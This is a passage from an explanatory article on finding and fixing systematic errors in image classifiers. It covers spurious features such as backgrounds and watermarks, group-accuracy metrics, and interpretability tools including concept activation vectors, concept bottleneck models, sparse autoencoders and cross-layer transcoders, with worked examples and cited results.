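# Finding and correcting errors in vision networks through their interpretable internal features

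## Systematic errors in image classifiers and why test accuracy hides them

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as horse or car, or healthy or cancerous tissue. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled pictures instead of writing the rules by hand. They then measure the network's accuracy on a test set of labelled pictures kept out of training. This test reveals whether a network has only memorised its training pictures. It is much less likely to reveal that a network gets the right answer from the wrong part of the picture, because the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and have the same coincidental patterns. If most cows in the collection stand on grass, a network that relies on grass to identify cows can still label most of the cows in the test set correctly.

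Semantic debugging is a family of methods for finding bugs inside a network, describing them in words people understand, and changing the network or its training data to remove them. A *bug* is a systematic error with a describable cause. For example, a classifier has a bug if it fails on waterbirds whenever they stand on land, but not if it gets one photograph in fifty wrong and the failures have nothing in common. The description of the waterbird bug suggests where to look, because some part of the network probably responds to water.

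### From pixels to a class

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and puts them through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights. The numbers a layer produces for an image are that layer's *representation* of the image. Representations in early layers mostly track edges and colours, and those in later layers track textures, parts and whole objects.

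For debugging it helps to cut the network in two, as Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, do. Everything before the cut is the encoder, or feature extractor, and everything after it is the head. If the cut falls just before the last layer, the arithmetic is short. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, and for a choice between two classes the last layer computes

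$$w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_d z_d + b$$

and picks one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. In ResNet-50, a standard network that appears in many of the experiments below, $d$ is 2,048.

Each coordinate $z_i$ is a *neuron*. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image, a neuron is one channel, meaning all the responses of one filter across the image. A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons. For weights $v_1, \dots, v_d$, the sum $v_1 z_1 + \dots + v_d z_d$ measures how far the image lies along that direction. Directions matter because ordinary training doesn't force a property of images to line up with a single neuron. A *feature* is a neuron or direction that responds to some property of images, and a *concept* is a property that people can name, such as "striped" or "water in the background". Much of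 the work in this field is matching the network's features to human concepts.

### Waterbirds

The running example is a set of edited photographs in which the background is a misleading cue that the researchers controlled. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) created them by cutting birds out of photographs, using existing outlines, and pasting them onto pictures of ocean, lake, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. The network has to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds, which are all the other species. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so a network that classified images by background alone would be right on 95% of them.

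The background is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it correlates with the class in the training data but does not make an image belong to the class. Spurious features are also called "shortcuts", "confounders" or "Clever Hans features". Class and background together divide the images into four *groups*, and a *group label* records which group an image belongs to.

| Group | Training images | Share | Test accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 |
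|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.5% |

The group sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). Its text matches them to the wrong groups, so the table follows Sagawa and colleagues, whose smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. The accuracies come from *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023). *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses Waterbirds, both with the two small "minority" groups and without them. The second case is harsher because no training image shows a bird on a mismatched background.

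### Three ways to score the same classifier

Let group $g$ contain $n_g$ of the $N$ test images, and let $a_g$ be the share of them that the classifier gets right. Three summaries are in common use:

- overall accuracy, $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N} a_g$, in which large groups count for more;
- average group accuracy, the plain mean of the $a_g$, in which every group counts the same;
- worst-group accuracy, the smallest $a_g$.

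Suppose a test set of 1,000 images has 490 landbirds on land, 10 landbirds on water, 10 waterbirds on land and 490 waterbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background gets all 980 images in the two large groups right and all 20 in the small groups wrong. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but its average group accuracy is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%, the same as random guessing, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A classifier that uses the bird and gets 98% right in every group also has an overall accuracy of 98%, so overall accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer it.

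The proportions in the imaginary case come from Delzer and Bender, who trained small networks on 800 images and validated them on 200, both split into groups of 49%, 1%, 1% and 49%. (Engineers use a validation set to test a model while they are still choosing between versions of it.) In one task, the network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, and the brightness of the background correlated with the answer. Its accuracy on the validation set was 97.5% overall, but the average across groups was 49.7% and the worst group's accuracy was 0%, so the imaginary case is only slightly exaggerated. On a test set with equal groups, overall accuracy fell to 51.1%. Even someone with group labels could hardly have relied on the validation set to reveal the problem, because it had only two images from each minority group.

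The effect is milder on Waterbirds. Weighting the four accuracies in the table by each group's share of the training data gives an overall accuracy of about 98%, while the average group accuracy is 88.9% and accuracy for waterbirds on land is 72.9%. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier measured a wider gap for the same type of network, with 97.3% overall and 60.0% on the worst group. Training with a strong penalty on large weights gave 95.7% overall and 21.3% on the worst group, and stopping after a single pass through the data gave 93.8% and 6.7%. Across these three networks, overall accuracy varied by less than four points, while worst-group accuracy varied by more than fifty.

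Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either. The network with 60.0% accuracy on its worst group had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. With so few exceptions, it could memorise each one and still use the background to classify new images. The gap also appears in ordinary photographs, not just composite images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to recognise blond hair reached 94.8% accuracy overall but 41.1% on its worst group, blond men, who made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

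All these calculations need group labels, so someone must first think to check a feature such as the background or gender, and nobody has thought to check most spurious features.

### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known case of a feature that nobody had thought of comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used it to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image by fixed formulas and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, a score for how well a classifier ranks the horse pictures above the rest, with 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model.

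Bach and colleagues then computed heatmaps, which divide a classifier's score for an image among the image's pixels. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, in both the training and test sets, so relying on it improved the model's test accuracy.

A heatmap only hints at what a classifier uses, but editing the image gives stronger evidence. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) removed the tag from a horse picture, and the Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified it as "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output. They also clustered the heatmaps of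 a whole dataset so that nobody had to inspect them one at a time. Their title refers to Hans, a real horse that seemed to understand questions but was following the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see the face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

This network ignored the tag, but other neural networks can have this sort of fault. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from the Berlin institute BIFOLD, describes it in CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in one shared space and on which many other models are built. PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, correctly represents two similar lung X-rays as similar, but largely because both images contain writing. According to BIFOLD, common benchmarks do not detect this fault, and models built on CLIP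 can inherit it. This is a particular problem for debugging, because many debugging methods use CLIP to name features.

### Why networks settle on simple cues

A classifier can label a photograph of a gull on the sea by the bird or by the water. Ordinary training tends to favour the simpler cue, even when the other is just as predictive. Shah and colleagues showed this clearly in a 2020 experiment, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits. Each training image joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to classify it. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks also ignored the photograph, and several standard remedies failed to correct this.

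Networks can rely on simple cues even when more complex ones predict better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied on a few coarse patterns in images even though fine texture was more predictive. It explains that training changes weights in proportion to the gradient, which keeps pushing in the same direction for a simple feature but fluctuates for a complex one. The network therefore learns the simple feature faster, which leaves little error to drive learning of the complex one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that simple features have this early advantage because networks first learn whatever varies most across the raw images, often background or colour. In its test case of coloured digits, colour alone accounted for about a quarter of the pixel variation.

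Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more general account, which also predicts when the preference should give way. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections to it, so its length is

$$L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{labels, given the rule}).$$

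Suppose, for example, that the background rule takes 100 bits to state and is wrong on 5% of images, with each correction taking 10 bits, while a rule about the bird's shape takes 2,000 bits and is never wrong. For 1,000 images, the background rule needs 100 + 500 = 600 bits, far fewer than the shape rule. For 10,000 images, it needs 5,100 bits, more than the shape rule. More data can thus lead a network to abandon a simple shortcut, provided that the data contain exceptions to it. The theory also predicts that a small dataset can keep a network from relying on an unreliable cue when that cue is the more complicated one. Kasetty and colleagues trained networks on a partly synthetic benchmark and found that they moved from feature to feature in the order the theory predicts.

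Delzer and Bender's results fit the general pattern. With the same 49/1/1/49 split, worst-group test accuracy was 1.8% when the spurious feature was background brightness, 7.3% when it was the opacity of a watermark, 9.2% when it was the colour cast of a hospital's tissue images, and 38.2% when it was a person's gender, which is much harder to extract from pixels. The ranking is only moderately reliable because they trained one network per dataset and the tasks differed in other ways.

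### Where the fault can lie

Bugs come in three kinds, and the repair depends on the kind.

*Reliance on a spurious feature* is the one described so far: the classifier's answer depends on the water or the copyright tag.

*A missing or badly encoded concept* is a fault of the encoder. If no neuron or direction separates webbed feet from other feet, the last layer cannot use the difference, whatever its weights. Le and colleagues found an example of bad encoding in a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the images they used, nearly half of the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Some neurons responded to the lesion, and others mainly to the patch or to irrelevant areas. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. Removing a neuron of this third kind loses information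 about the lesion, while keeping it allows the patch to influence the classification.

*Misuse of a sound representation* is a fault of the last layer: the encoder supplies good features for the bird, but the weights $w_i$ are larger for the background features. *Last Layer Re-Training* bases its remedy on the claim that this fault is common, and Waterbirds offers good evidence for it. When Le and colleagues retrained only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%. The encoder had not changed, so its features must already have contained the information about the bird.

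The categories overlap. For example, a classifier may rely on the background because of a poor encoding, a misweighted last layer, or both. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) tries to distinguish encoder faults from head faults automatically. It uses CLIP to express a network's representations as named concepts and compares the resulting statistics.

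Debugging then follows a fairly fixed order. The engineer chooses which internal features to inspect and gives them names that other people can check. The engineer then looks for features that might cause errors, starting from known errors if there are any and otherwise from features that look out of place for their class. Because a feature found this way may not be the cause, the engineer changes it, or the matching part of the image, and checks whether the network's answers change. If they do, the engineer either removes the feature from the trained network or retrains on better data, then measures accuracy in every group again. Named features could spare people much of the work of labelling images by group.

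## Choosing which internal features to inspect

An engineer who suspects that a bird classifier relies on water must first decide which numbers inside the network to look at. The network's own neurons are the obvious choice because they already exist. The engineer could instead compute a direction in the network's representation from example images, train a classifier whose predictions must pass through named concepts, or train a second network to rewrite the representation in more readable units. Some of these alternatives require a lot of labelling, and others a lot of computing. The further a method moves from the network's own numbers, the greater the risk that it describes something the network doesn't do.

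### Single neurons, and why one may respond to several things

Inspecting a neuron requires no further training and no labels. The engineer runs a few thousand images through the network, sorts them by the neuron's value $z_i$, and looks at those with the highest values. If they all show open water, "water" is a reasonable first guess at what the neuron tracks. The neuron is certainly part of the network's computation, because the last layer multiplies $z_i$ by $w_i$.

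Sometimes, though, the top images fall into two or three unrelated heaps. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write a representation with $n$ coordinates as

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

where each $f_j$ is a feature's direction and $a_j$ is how strongly the feature is present. For any one image, most of the $a_j$ are zero. A layer of 2,048 neurons has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more if they may overlap a little. The overlap does little harm as long as the features involved seldom appear in the same image.

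Here is a made-up case with two neurons and three features, each present at strength 5. (Neurons can take negative values in many layers, including those of the transformers discussed below.)

| Property in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 5 | 0 |
| Bamboo | −3 | 4 |
| Hooked beak | −3 | −4 |

A value of −3 on neuron 1 could mean bamboo or a hooked beak, so no single name fits the neuron. An engineer who tried to remove the water by setting neuron 1 to zero would also distort the representation of the beak, which the classifier needs. The same problem arises in a real network, where Le and colleagues found neurons that responded to the skin lesion in some images and to the coloured patch in others.

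### Concept activation vectors

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) starts from the other end: the engineer picks the concept and looks for its direction. Kim and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. It needs two piles of images, one with the concept and one without, and a network cut in two as before, whose head turns $z$ into a score $h_k(z)$ for each class $k$. A linear classifier learns to separate the piles from $z$ alone. It looks for weights $v$ and an offset $b$ such that

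$$v \cdot z + b > 0 \text{ with the concept}, \qquad v \cdot z + b \le 0 \text{ without it.}$$

The boundary between the two is flat, and the CAV is its *normal*, the vector $v$ at right angles to it. The classifiers rarely separate the two perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts their usual accuracy at 80–95%.

There is a simpler recipe. Give each image a label $q$, 1 if it has the concept and 0 if not, and compute

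$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)}.$$

If a share $p$ of the images has the concept, the numerator equals $p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ and the denominator equals $p(1-p)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average representations of the images with and without the concept. So the CAV is the difference of means, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. Delzer and Bender prefer this version, citing experiments by Pahde and colleagues in which it followed the true direction of a spurious feature more closely when the data were noisy. A linear classifier may give a neuron a large weight only because it helps cancel noise in another neuron.

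A direction that separates the piles shows that the network *encodes* the concept. Whether the head *uses* it is another matter, and for that Kim and colleagues take the gradient of the class score along the CAV:

$$S_k(z) = \nabla_z h_k(z) \cdot v.$$

If $S_k$ is positive, a small push towards the concept raises the score of class $k$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S_k$ is positive, and the method compares it with the scores of random directions to rule out chance. When the head is only the last layer, the class score is $w_k \cdot z + b_k$, its gradient is $w_k$, and the sensitivity is $w_k \cdot v$ for every image. With $w_k = (0.5, -1)$ and $v = (4, -1)$, for example, it is 2 + 1 = 3. Because the sensitivity is the same for every image, the TCAV score can only be 0% or 100%. The size of the sensitivity is therefore more informative at this layer, provided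 the engineer first scales all CAVs to the same length.

The method requires little labelling, but the images need to be chosen carefully. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with under 2% of the birds on land. A "water" CAV computed from all of these images would point from landbirds to waterbirds about as much as from land to water. Delzer and Bender avoid this by drawing both sets of images from a single class, for instance waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, although the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land.

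Nicolson and colleagues show that the choice of images for the pile without the concept matters. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed CAVs from 70 images per concept. With random images as the second pile, the linear classifiers for clinical concepts such as irregular streaks were right only 50–65% of the time, which is close to guessing. With images that experts had marked as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%. For likely spurious features, such as dark corners or a ruler in the picture, it was 80–90%, probably because these are simpler. This is encouraging for debugging, since CAVs captured the unwanted features best. However, an engineer can't fairly compare a network's sensitivity to rulers with its sensitivity to streaks, because the "streaks" vector may barely represent streaks.

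Even an accurate CAV can mislead when concepts are correlated in the training data. Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Elements, whose images contain coloured and textured shapes, and trained a network on a version in which only triangles were red. The network appeared sensitive to red when it identified striped triangles. But it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not need the colour. The "red" vector pointed partly towards triangles. The apparent sensitivity disappeared on a version of the dataset without this link between colour and shape. Spurious features are correlated with their class by definition, so this problem is very common in debugging.

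A CAV can also encode position. When Nicolson and colleagues used example images with stripes only on the left, the vector represented "stripes on the left", and parts of the representation that covered the right side contributed almost nothing. An engineer who built a CAV for the copyright tag from images with the tag in the bottom left corner could therefore miss a network's reliance on tags elsewhere. In a convolutional network, the engineer can check for this by plotting the length of the vector at each position.

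### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) is a classifier designed for inspection from the start. It has two parts, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes as a concept encoder $g$ and a classifier head $f$:

$$\hat{c} = g(\text{image}), \qquad \text{class} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(\text{image})).$$

The encoder outputs one number per named concept, such as 0.9 for "webbed feet" and 0.1 for "hooked beak", and the head predicts the class from these numbers alone. An engineer can therefore overwrite a concept's number by hand and see how the predicted class changes. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses such interventions to trace groups of errors to concepts.

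In its original form, the method needs a label for every concept on every training image. Labelling twenty concepts on the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds would take about 96,000 yes-or-no judgements, twenty times as many as labelling the backgrounds. Later designs save this work by getting the concepts from other models. The label-free CBM, for example, uses a language model to propose concepts and CLIP to score them, so it can inherit CLIP's faults.

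The main weakness is *leakage*, where the concept values carry information that their names don't cover. Suppose $g$ outputs 0.91 for the feet of gulls and 0.97 for the feet of pelicans. Both values mean "webbed", but $f$ can learn to tell the birds apart from the difference. It could also learn to infer the background from such differences, and the model would then depend on water even though every concept describes the bird. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classes leakage as a form of shortcut learning, so a model used to find shortcuts can itself rely on one.

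Whether $f$ can learn a code hidden in the decimals depends on how the engineer trains the two parts. It can't if it learns from the true concept labels, which are all 0 or 1, but it can if it learns from the outputs of $g$ or if both parts learn together. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses another partial remedy, which is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches $f$. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some models lose much of their accuracy when the head can use only the concepts, because the list of concepts doesn't capture enough information for the task.

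Measurements suggest that leakage varies a lot with the design. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled the concepts, after which a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance. In its tests, the label-free CBM leaked strongly, while the new design it proposes showed no sign of leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does. The score was 0.052 for a standard CBM and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant. A low score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the answer, however. A third design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts.

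A more basic objection to using a CBM to debug an existing classifier is that the CBM is a different model and explains only its own decisions. *Post-hoc* CBMs narrow the gap by keeping the trained encoder and adding a concept layer on top, but they still replace the original last layer. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds that the concept layer can be wrong even without leakage if its training examples are a different kind of image from those in the task. For example, a "striped" detector might be trained on photographs of fabric and then applied to birds.

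### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that takes a representation $z$, rewrites it as a long list of features $s$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $z$ from the list:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, z + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}}\, s + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

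$$\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |s_i|,$$

in which the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest features. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the SAE rewrites the 768 numbers for each patch of an image as 8,192 features, with $\lambda = 0.01$.

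A small example uses the two neurons from the table above and an SAE with three features. The feature directions are (1, 0) for water, (−0.6, 0.8) for bamboo and (−0.6, −0.8) for a hooked beak. The encoder uses the same directions, the offsets are zero, and $\lambda = 0.1$.

A picture of bamboo gives $z = (-3, 4)$. The encoder computes

- water: 1 × (−3) + 0 × 4 = −3, which becomes 0;
- bamboo: −0.6 × (−3) + 0.8 × 4 = 5;
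- hooked beak: −0.6 × (−3) − 0.8 × 4 = −1.4, which becomes 0.

This gives $s = (0, 5, 0)$. The decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4), which matches the input exactly, so the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The SAE has turned the two neuron values, an ambiguous −3 and a 4, into a single bamboo feature with strength 5.

The penalty makes this the preferred answer. The list $s = (1.2, 6, 1)$ also rebuilds $z$ perfectly, because the extra amounts cancel out. But its loss is 0.1 × 8.2 = 0.82, so training pushes towards the one-feature description.

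If water and bamboo appear in the same picture, each at strength 5, the representation is (5, 0) + (−3, 4) = (2, 4), and the encoder outputs $s = (2, 2, 0)$. It identifies the right two features but gives each a strength of 2 instead of 5, so the decoder reconstructs only (0.8, 1.6). Overlapping directions interfere when their features occur together, which happens often in a dataset full of spurious correlations.

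An SAE needs no labels and may find features nobody thought to look for. But these features come without names, so a person or an automated method has to name thousands of them.

### How well SAEs work on images

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in vision. They trained SAEs on the final representations of three encoders: DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; CLIP; and a ResNet trained only on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each encoder, they fitted one linear classifier to the original representation and another to the SAE features. They tested both classifiers on ImageNet and on *out-of-distribution* images, which have the same classes but look different. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the original representation and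 then for the SAE features.

| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons, sculptures | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

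Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve out-of-distribution accuracy. The table supports this for five of the twelve comparisons. DINOv2's accuracy falls by nearly nine points on paintings and cartoons, and the ResNet's falls in every comparison. They suggest that the ResNet's representation is too specific to ImageNet to contain general features worth separating. This exception matters here because many debugging experiments use a ResNet-50. Where accuracy did rise, the greater number of features is probably not the reason, because SAEs without the sparsity penalty did about as well as the original representation.

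The same researchers also tested whether the features match categories that people use. For each feature, they took the classes on which it was active, found the smallest category in a standard dictionary of word meanings that contained them all, and computed how much of that category the feature covered. Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 593 of 491,520 SAE features (about one in 800) covered more than 75% of their category, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the network's 61,440 neurons. One late layer had features for whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

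Korznikov and colleagues are more sceptical about what such successes prove. They began with artificial representations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so that they could check whether an SAE had found the right ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation. However, three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. If this carries over to images, SAEs could miss features that matter for debugging, such as a copyright tag that appears in a fifth of the horse pictures but is rare in the collection as a whole.

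Their main comparison used only language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside restricted ones, in which they froze the encoder or decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from a random start. If the usual tests detect real features, the restricted SAEs should fail them.

| Test on language models | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
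|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which slightly overstates the result. The figures come from different baselines for different tests, and in the repeated runs the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts. But the margins are small. A readable description of a feature is much weaker evidence than it looks if nearly random features get descriptions almost as good.

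The study covers images only in an appendix on CLIP. Korznikov and colleagues took existing SAEs for four layers and SAEs of the same shape with completely random weights, and compared by eye the images that activated their rarely active features. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, so the difference was "not always sharp". Without scores, this comparison can't show whether the near-tie in language models holds for vision. Still, an engineer can take the simple precaution of inspecting some random features too before trusting an interpretation of a trained one.

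### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes one layer at a time, while a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) is meant to describe how features in early layers produce the computation in later ones. Researchers apply CLTs to *vision transformers*, networks that cut an image into patches and keep a separate representation, or *token*, for each. Most also have a class token, which collects information from the whole image for the final decision. Every layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP step, which processes each token separately.

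A CLT replaces the MLPs. Let $r^l$ be the input to the MLP in layer $l$ and $o^l$ its output. The CLT computes

$$s^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l\, r^l), \qquad \hat{o}^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, s^{l'},$$

where $\phi$ sets most features to zero. Training minimises the error $\lVert o^l - \hat{o}^l \rVert^2$ summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. A feature in layer 3 thus has its own decoder for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the end. For a transformer with 12 layers that makes 78 decoders and 12 encoders, compared with 24 matrices for a dozen separate SAEs.

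Encoder and decoder weights don't change from image to image, so an engineer can multiply a feature's decoder directions by a later feature's encoder weights to see how strongly the first feeds the second. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, did this and then weighted each connection by how often the two features were active together. To check that the connections matter, they set the ten most strongly connected features for each of 50 ImageNet classes to their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while doing the same to random features left it at 66%. When they chose the features by unweighted connections, accuracy fell only to 48%.

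They also compared CLTs with SAEs of the same size. For each class, they kept a small set of features, replaced all others with their averages, and measured faithfulness, which is how much of the class score remained. For example, if the score is 10 for the full network, 2 with every feature averaged, and 8 with only the small set kept, faithfulness is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 75%. On CLIP, the CLT beat the SAE by 24.4% on average.

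Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* They replaced the MLP outputs with the CLT's outputs and let the network run. CLIP's normal accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, is 61.65%. Accuracy was 62.08% with replacements in the last five layers, and 61.74% with replacements in all layers but only for the class token. When they replaced every token in every layer, accuracy dropped to 51.12%, because small errors in early layers grow as they pass through later layers.

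CLTs might be just as faithful without their cross-layer decoders. Chatzoudis and colleagues ran the same test with ordinary transcoders, which predict each MLP's output from that layer's features alone, and these did slightly better under full replacement (53.89%). Chen and colleagues compared CLTs with SAEs but not with ordinary transcoders, so the gain they found might come simply from modelling what the MLP does. The cross-layer decoders do let researchers trace a feature through the network, but only along the MLP paths. Neither group models attention directly, although attention carries information about a watery background to the class token. Korznikov and colleagues have not tried their random baselines on transcoders.

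### The choice of layer

All of these methods except the CLT require the engineer to pick a layer, and the result may depend on which one. Engineers usually pick a late layer, but a colour cast or a texture may be clearer in an earlier one. Delzer and Bender treat the layer as a setting to tune.

Nicolson and colleagues found that concept activation vectors (CAVs) for the same concept can lead to opposite conclusions in different layers. In one network trained on the Elements dataset, the concept "cross" seemed to raise a class's score in one layer and lower it in the next, even though the CAVs in every layer identified the concept with over 93% accuracy. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in the penultimate layer tested but not in earlier ones. Outright contradictions were rare, at 5.5% of cases in Elements and 2.1% in ImageNet, but weaker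 disagreement was common. Disagreement is expected because the layers in between are nonlinear. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two CAVs in different layers can have the same effect only under conditions that a real network is very unlikely to meet. They recommend computing CAVs in several layers, and a finding that holds in only one deserves some suspicion.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the layer. Olson and colleagues found hardly any active features in the early layers of DINOv2 because they trained on the class token, which contains little information at that stage. Patch tokens are better for finding early texture features. In convolutional layers, averaging each channel over the image gives a short, less noisy representation but discards location, which may be the most informative property of a watermark.

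A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can help narrow down which layers' features to inspect. Chatzoudis and colleagues used one to split CLIP's final MLP output into contributions from all 12 layers. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, keeping only the four largest contributions for each image left accuracy at 80.56%, as good as with all twelve, while removing only the largest lowered it to 74.94%. The layers that contribute most for a given image are therefore a sensible place to start.

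Single neurons and CAVs in a few late layers take almost no compute to inspect, so they suit a first look at an existing classifier. An SAE or a CLT is worth the extra compute when the engineer doesn't already suspect a particular cause of the errors.

| Choice | Labels needed | Faithfulness to the original network | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | None | Exact, but one neuron may mix several properties | One pass over the images |
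| CAV | Dozens of images with and without each concept, ideally from one class | A direction in the network's own representation; may include correlated concepts and vary by layer | One pass and a linear fit |
| CBM | Every concept on every training image, or scores from a model such as CLIP | Low: explains a new or partly new model, and concept values may leak | Training a new classifier, or new final layers |
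| SAE | None for training | Approximate; good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features | Moderate: about 12 hours on one GPU for each of Korznikov and colleagues' language-model SAEs |
| CLT | None for training | Good in late layers, worse when it replaces all of them; leaves out attention | Highest: Chen and colleagues trained on 250 million tokens, with decoders between all pairs of layers |

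## Giving the features names people can check

To name a neuron or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, an engineer looks at the images that activate it most and describes what those images, or the relevant patches of them, have in common. This description is only a first guess, so the engineer then tests it on new images. The test matters a great deal in debugging because an engineer may later delete part of a network based on its name.

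### What makes a good test of a name

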